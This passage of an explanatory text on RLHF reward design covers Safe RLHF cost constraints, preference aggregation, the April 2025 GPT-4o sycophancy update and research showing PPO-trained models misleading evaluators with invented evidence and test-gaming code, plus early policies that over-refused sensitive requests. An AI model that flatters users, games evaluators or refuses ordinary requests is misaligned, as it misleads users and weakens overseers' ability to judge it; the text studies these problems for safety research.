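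Predicting whether an edit would improve quality was harder. The researchers forecast how each edit would change the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward supplied by two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the edits accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best early on tended to be the worst. A short trial run would have been misleading in the same way. The policies had moved furthest after edits that cut the reward for headings, and the first forecast no longer described their incentives. The researchers recommend recalculating the forecast during training.

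The method also worked on ordinary upgrades, which replaced the original reward model with one trained on more data or built on another language model. It explained 66% of the changes in behavior, and the ranking by quality did not reverse. All three upgrades increased formatting and length while raising the gold reward. The longer answers may have been better, but only human readers could confirm that, because the gold reward came from two Skywork-V2 models, a series in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found higher scores for triple spaces and invented details.

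## Safe RLHF (2023): one score for conflicting aims

Even a reward model with no bias towards length or formatting would have to reduce everything people want from a response to one number. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. Full instructions would help the user but might also help a burglar, while a refusal would help neither. A labeler choosing between them has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different labelers will weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labelers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and combined the two judgments only during PPO.

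### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic had measured the conflict a year earlier in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. Those trained only on helpfulness usually scored the more harmful response higher, presumably because a fuller answer to a dangerous request is also more harmful.

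The conflict may be less symmetrical than this suggests. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a reward model on only the harmlessness half of Anthropic's public dataset. It got 49.5% of helpfulness comparisons right, which is about chance rather than well below it.

Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data worked much better, especially for large reward models. When Anthropic's researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. They suggested that large models distinguish harmful requests from reasonable ones more accurately, and can then score each kind by its own standard.

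The policies still failed to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, so the policies had reached the top of the range for harmlessness while they could still improve a lot on helpfulness. The data made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn in the conversations about harmful requests. As a result, the reward model was trained on few examples of a good reply, such as one that explains why a request is dangerous. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in PPO, which meant setting the balance by hand.

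### A cost with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues at Peking University worked with 70 annotators who had passed a test scored against the researchers' own answers. The annotators first marked each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness, so annotators don't have to decide which of the two aims matters more.

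The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model with the pairwise loss. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a second network, the cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −ln σ(C_w − C_l) − ln σ(s_w C_w) − ln σ(s_l C_l)

C_w is the cost of the more harmful response, and C_l is the cost of the other. Each s is +1 if the annotators marked that response unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two treat each safety mark as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. An unsafe response should therefore have a positive cost and a safe one a negative cost.

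These extra terms give the cost a meaningful zero, which the pairwise loss alone can't do. Suppose both responses in a pair are unsafe, and compare two sets of costs that differ by a constant of 4:

| Costs | Pairwise term | Safety terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 + 0.31 | 0.49 |
| −1 and −3 | 0.13 | 1.31 + 3.05 | 4.49 |

The pairwise term is the same in both rows, but the safety terms penalize the second row because two unsafe responses fall on the safe side of zero. In the first round of training, the cost model's sign matched the annotators' safety marks 95.62% of the time on held-out data, compared with about 85% in the next two rounds.

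### A penalty that adjusts itself

With a fixed zero, a developer can state safety as a limit instead of mixing it into the reward. Ideally, no response would ever have a cost above 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost:

maximize the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. To solve the problem, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which turns the limit into a penalty:

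min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ J_C

J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost minus the limit. For a given λ, PPO trains the policy to raise R − λC. It computes one set of advantages from the reward and another from the cost, then combines them with weights 1/(1 + λ) and −λ/(1 + λ).

Between updates to the policy, the program also updates λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C

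Suppose λ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.04, its value in the later rounds. If the average cost is 5 above the limit, ln λ rises by 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22, whereas an average cost 5 below the limit would reduce λ to 0.82. The penalty grows while the policy is too harmful on average and shrinks once the policy meets the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight in PPO training. The program estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs, so one unusual batch has little effect.

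The researchers compared Safe RLHF with ordinary PPO on R − νC, where the weight ν stays fixed. They tried seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The low and high weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the responses, still rated the improvement as smaller than Safe RLHF's.

In theory, a fixed weight should be able to do as well. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, proved that the best policy under an average-cost limit and a KL penalty has the same form as under a KL penalty alone, with r − λc in place of r. A developer who knew the final λ could fix it from the start and aim for the same policy. Safe RLHF is therefore best understood as a way to find the weight, and the seven fixed weights may not have included the right one. A changing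 λ may also help when training stops well short of the ideal policy, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The same proof allows a search for λ that takes less compute. The average cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises, so a program can try values of λ on a small set of sampled responses, without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling can then pick the response with the highest r − λc. If the safety limit changes, the developer only has to repeat the search.

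### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. In each of three rounds, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO with the adjustable penalty. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke the latest model into harmful answers and added the prompts that worked to their prompt set.

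On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also compared the models' responses directly, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. The final model scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 higher for harmlessness, so people would be expected to prefer its response about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

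These are large improvements on both aims at once, and the human judgments make it unlikely that the policy had only learned to exploit errors in the cost model. It is unclear from these results how much the constraint contributed, because each round also added new comparisons and the later rounds added prompts aimed at the model's weaknesses. Alpaca-7B also had a lot of room to improve, since it answered about half of harmful requests.

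In the first round, the researchers also had annotators label the same responses with a single overall preference, then trained a policy on those labels with the conventional pipeline. This policy became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with each other on 61.65% of the overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged these separately. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels they sampled, but fewer than 80% of the overall preference labels.

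The higher agreement suggests that people find the separate questions easier to answer. It doesn't prove that separate labels produced the safer policy, because the two policies also differed in how PPO used the labels. Another test suggests that the cost model's design mattered too. When the researchers replaced its output with that of a plain safety classifier, trained to separate safe from unsafe responses but not to rank them, harmlessness improved far less.

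### Safe on average

The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Costs of −3, −3 and +4 average about −0.67, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the third response is unsafe. The stricter limit of −3 would reject this set but accept −10, −10 and +4. The model could therefore offset the cost of answering a dangerous question by refusing a harmless one even more firmly.

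Peng, Guo and colleagues called this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met that limit.

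Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with max(C, 0). Safe responses then count as 0, so they can't offset the cost of unsafe ones. For costs of −3, −3 and +4, the average becomes 1.33, and the penalty applies. PPO trains only for helpfulness on the safe responses in a batch, and for both helpfulness and safety on the unsafe ones. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
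|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SFT | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The fifth row shows compensation clearly, because the average cost is far below 0 even though the cost model rates almost a quarter of the responses unsafe. RePO reduced that share to less than a tenth, and its responses also earned slightly higher rewards than the starting model's. RePO's training used the same cost model that produced the third and fourth columns, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence of its advantage. GPT-4 rated responses to mostly different prompts, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the cost model's error.

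RePO loses the self-adjusting penalty. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, λ can only rise, and it keeps rising as long as some responses are unsafe. Peng and colleagues capped λ. Once it reaches the cap, RePO becomes a fixed-weight method whose weight someone has to choose.

Both methods also depend on a learned cost model, and PPO can exploit its errors just as it exploits a reward model's. In Safe RLHF, these errors can also weaken the penalty for harm. If the policy finds harmful responses that the cost model rates as safe, the average measured cost falls, λ falls with it, and PPO puts more weight on helpfulness. Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully to keep policies from writing meaningless text that could score well on both.

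### Confidence limits and worst cases

A developer estimates the average cost from a sample, so a policy might meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains on the others with a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, and then computes an upper bound on the average cost from the policy's responses to the prompts it set aside:

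upper bound = sample average + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test responses, and t is the value from Student's t-distribution for the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the program returns no model.

Suppose the cost limit is 0, the sample's average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 4, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. With 100 responses, the upper bound is −0.5 + 1.29 × 0.4 ≈ 0.02, so the policy fails. With 400 responses and the same average cost, the bound is about −0.24 and the policy passes, because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate.

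In 30 trials with small training sets, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the limit. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test catches unsafe models. In one trial at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

HC-RLHF's guarantee is narrower than "high-confidence safety" suggests. It covers only the average cost, so low-cost responses can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in training and that the cost model correctly identifies harm. HC-RLHF drops the safety terms from the cost model's loss and keeps only the pairwise term, so the zero point of the cost scale is arbitrary. An average cost below 0 therefore no longer means that annotators would label a typical response safe.

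Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, dealt with the average itself. Their method, RAD, sorts the policy's costs and the reference model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. It then requires the improvements to reach a set average. Adding a constant to every cost changes nothing, since the constant cancels. The costs below are invented:

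| | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2 | 0 | 5 | |
| Policy A | −6 | −3 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Policy B | −12 | −3 | 6 | 4.33 |

RAD's measure counts only the positions where the policy improved, so policy B does better than policy A even though B's worst response is more harmful than the reference model's. The proof that RAD reduces risk assumes that no position gets worse, which the researchers say is typically close to true by the end of training. A developer can give more weight to the highest costs. If only the highest-cost position counts, policy A improves by 1 and policy B by 0.

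The experiments suggest that this weighting matters more than the comparison of whole distributions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe according to the cost model. For RAD, the figure was 92% when all positions had equal weight and 96% when the weights rose smoothly towards the worst costs. GPT-4o-mini also judged responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The version with rising weights won 30.4% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 20.7% and tied the rest. The equally weighted version won 38.0% and lost 39.8%. Putting weight on the worst costs made some versions less helpful, but the one with rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

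### One score for people who disagree

Separate labels help when the developer knows which aims conflict, but often the conflict is between people, and the data doesn't record who chose what. Dai and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a third of the time even when they answered separate questions, and the cost model still had to give each response a single cost.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't in the reward model's input. It could be the labeler's income, mood or religion, or whether the instructions asked for helpfulness or harmlessness. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. For the others, the information could determine whether they can afford college.

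Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and find a paragraph on the grants a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them. The other 20% value it at +20. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The average value of the paragraph is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

so including it does more good than harm. But each comparison records only which response a user preferred, and 80% prefer the one without the paragraph. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores that response higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

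Reinforcement learning then makes the model follow the majority almost every time. If the reference model includes the paragraph half the time and the KL weight is 0.1, the best policy is e^(1.39/0.1), or about a million, times as likely to leave the paragraph out as to include it. A fifth of the users wanted the information, but almost none of them would get it.

More data wouldn't help. If low-income students valued the paragraph at +2 instead of +20, its average value would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be better, but the comparisons would still split 80% to 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can recover the average value of responses from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. The ordinary method does rank responses by average value when people's disagreements are similar random noise on every response. That may be roughly true of careless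 labeling, but not of a group with a strong shared interest.

They also proved that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the single score instead ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. This old voting rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B then ranks first with an average of 70%, compared with 60% for A, even though most labelers prefer A to B.

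| Response | Wins against the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of people prefer A to B. A would have come first if nobody had sampled response C, so the winner depends partly on which other responses happen to be in the data. The 60% could also make their favorite win by falsely ranking B last, which would drop B's count to 40%.

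B may well be the better compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. But a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons adopts this voting rule, probably without meaning to.

Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data has the same effect, with two sets of instructions instead of two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

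Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response or that instructions conflict. When they trained such a model on the mixed data and scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the model favored the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. They didn't train any policies with these reward models, so PPO might still find responses that get a high score with a misleadingly narrow range.

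Caution of this kind suits jailbreaks, where a refusal is an acceptable answer. It doesn't settle what to tell the students, because either response leaves one group dissatisfied. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the reward depend on the user, so the chatbot could mention grants to those who want to hear about them. This requires some information about each user. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. There are usually many such policies, and choosing among them again means deciding how much each group's preferences should count.

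## The GPT-4o sycophancy update (2025): when people approve of the wrong answer

People can approve of an answer that is false or bad for them, and a reward based on their approval then trains the model to give more answers like it. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or in their interest.

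### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). It began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

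OpenAI trains its chat models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

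This can happen without either signal becoming less accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1.5 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so training favors it instead.

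OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, showed no problem, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

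The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the change then looks like an improvement in the test. Anthropic's two reward models had this weakness when both were trained on data from labelers who made the same mistake.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

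OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning but did not say whether the algorithm was PPO. It also did not explain how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward, what the primary signal was, or how much weight each signal had. It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the explanation is the company's own early assessment.

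The incident is evidence about rewards learned from human approval, not about PPO, because any algorithm that raised the same reward would have pushed the model in the same direction.

### Mispredicted and mistaken approval

A reward model's score can differ from the true quality of an answer in two ways:

score − quality = (score − approval) + (approval − quality)

The first difference is mispredicted approval, where the reward model incorrectly predicts which answer people prefer. For example, it may score a long answer higher although the labeler chose the short one. The second is mistaken approval, where people prefer the worse answer. Even a reward model that predicts their choice perfectly can then train the policy to give the worse answer.

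Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the reward model better at predicting which answers people approve of, but it doesn't help when people approve of the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. In a sample of 25 people, the correct answer would still win a majority about 15% of the time by chance, but in a sample of thousands it practically never would. As in the Pell Grants example, the reward model then scores the majority's choice higher, here by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the reference model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time and the KL weight is 0.1, the optimal policy gives it 86.5% of the time.

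Asking several people about each pair has a similar limit. If each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority of five chooses it 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority chooses it only 32% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed this mathematically using the preferences of a whole population, so their argument does not depend on a shortage of data. When a user holds a false belief, a small amount of optimization makes the model agree more often if agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. The effect is largest when the starting model is equally likely to agree or to correct the user, and it disappears when the model nearly always does one of them.

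### Convincing answers against correct ones

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out what people favor when they choose between two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression predicted the labelers' choices from those features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

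Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response won. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was small. But in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PPO amplified a preference for length that was also small.

The researchers then compared true and false answers directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They used three kinds of response: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic argument for the misconception. To make the sycophantic response as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

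The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic response to the brief correction 95% of the time. The brief correction was at a disadvantage because it gave no reasons, and the reward model may have favored the fuller answer. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

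Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic response with a correct one that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correct response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the false beliefs themselves, so when they chose the sycophantic response, it was because they found it convincing, not because it flattered them. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept, because GPT-4 wrote about half of the misconceptions and a definitive result would need better fact-checking.

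Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly based its feedback on whether users liked a text, and it more often repeated their mistakes about who had written a poem. Best-of-n sampling from another model, with n up to 32, made it repeat those mistakes less often and made its answers depend less on the user's opinion. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

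Before each conversation, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic responses. Part of the problem was therefore what the reward model had learned to reward, not only an inability to recognize false answers.

### When the person asking is also the judge

Thumbs ratings come from the person who asked the question, who may have a stake in the answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with questions about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time.

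They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read either a sycophantic response or one that matched the community's verdict. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
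|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on their ratings would correctly predict that people prefer the sycophantic model.

The imagined conflicts give clearer evidence that people approved of wrong answers, because a Reddit forum had judged who was right, though its judgment is not definitive. In the real conflicts, nobody else knew who was right, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologize. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they did.

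### Evaluators before and after PPO

The training itself can also cause people to make more mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether PPO makes wrong answers harder to detect, using two tasks where correctness could be checked independently of the evaluators' opinions.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot site. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. For the reward, the researchers used a rule that a program had to pass the two simplest of the tests that came with the problem. They chose it because their evaluators mostly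 relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories, who had the full text and three minutes for each question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether a response came from before or after PPO, and no one saw the same question twice. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted as correct. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

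| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. They were no less careful after the model was trained, since they still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

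The programming task is the clearer example of mistaken approval. The correlation between the two-test rule used as the reward and evaluators' judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between actual correctness and those judgments was only 0.49. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less.

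### A disputed experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found problems that make the story results much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. During training, the program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The policy usually could not find the correct answer, and the reward models could not check it, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

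Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward again rose without any gain in accuracy, and the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO.

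This is strong evidence that the missing text kept the policy from learning to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about why accuracy had fallen while the reward rose. When the researchers brought back the problems with missing text but kept the new model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell, so the change of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or train with the specific reward model.

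Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was deliberate, because people often judge answers without reading everything. That is a reasonable situation to study, but their paper had not described the setup this way. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. None of these replies includes a corrected version of that experiment.

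The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it has been trained with PPO, but not how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

### Can better feedback solve the problem?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. The paper classes careless mistakes as tractable because developers can improve working conditions and check the labels, and missing information as tractable because developers can show evaluators more. For example, another camera angle would have revealed that the robot hand only appeared to grasp the object.

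They classified two other problems as fundamental: people cannot judge very difficult work well, and people can be misled. In one study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half the critical errors in model-written summaries. Training evaluators better and giving them more time can reduce such mistakes, but optimizing a policy for approval will keep producing answers that benefit from the mistakes that remain.

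The argument is convincing about what human feedback can guarantee, but it doesn't show how much harm the remaining mistakes will do. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundary between their categories isn't sharp, and sycophancy falls into both. They list flattery of evaluators' biases as tractable, because developers can select and train evaluators, and again among the ways people can be misled.

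The corrected story experiment supports the more optimistic view. The general reward model was trained on ordinary human preferences, and giving it and the policy the full text was enough for PPO to improve accuracy substantially. This works when the necessary information exists and the reward model can use it. It wouldn't help someone who asks whether to apologize to a friend, because the model has only that person's account.

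An AI system can also help evaluators by criticizing an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

After the April update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people eventually discover that advice was bad, but not when they stay convinced it was good, as many participants in Cheng's study might.

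Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than it was before reinforcement learning. In the example with two answers, it would be 0.405, which cancels the flattering answer's advantage and leaves its probability at 10%. The method therefore prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what a model already has. A developer also needs to know when the user is wrong, because discouraging agreement with a user who is right would make the model less accurate.

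### Testing for sycophancy separately

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release even when users like the model. Sycophancy tests can avoid relying on approval. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, asked assistants to comment on the same argument twice, noting once that the user liked it and once that the user disliked it. Since the argument hadn't changed, a more favorable comment in the first case was a sign of sycophancy, whichever comment people preferred.

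They also tested what happened when a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training to find where this behavior begins. Models with only pretraining rarely gave up an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. If the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models abandoned confident answers as often as uncertain ones. The further training included SFT as well as preference training, so testing only before and after reinforcement learning could miss part of the cause.

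One test is unlikely to cover every form of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations that put a model under social pressure. A classifier given only the responses identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activations separated all three perfectly from the 14th layer onward. A correction might therefore reduce one kind and leave another that looks much the same in the text.

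Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticizes the research for not studying how people perceive the responses. Studying perception would be useful, but it can't replace tests that compare answers with the facts, since Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality.

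## The reward variance study (2025): why an accurate reward model can teach badly

In the cases so far, training mostly went wrong because a worse response earned a higher score than a better one. But a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly if the scores are nearly the same. The usual tests of reward models miss this problem because they check only the ranking.

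### How developers grade reward models

The standard measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Random guessing gets half the pairs right on average. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has 2,985 prompts with two responses each and covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

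*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Five of the six domains are factuality, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

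The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on it by scoring every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong than among the right answers. This is the only part of the benchmark where the size of a score difference counts.

### A correct order with tiny differences

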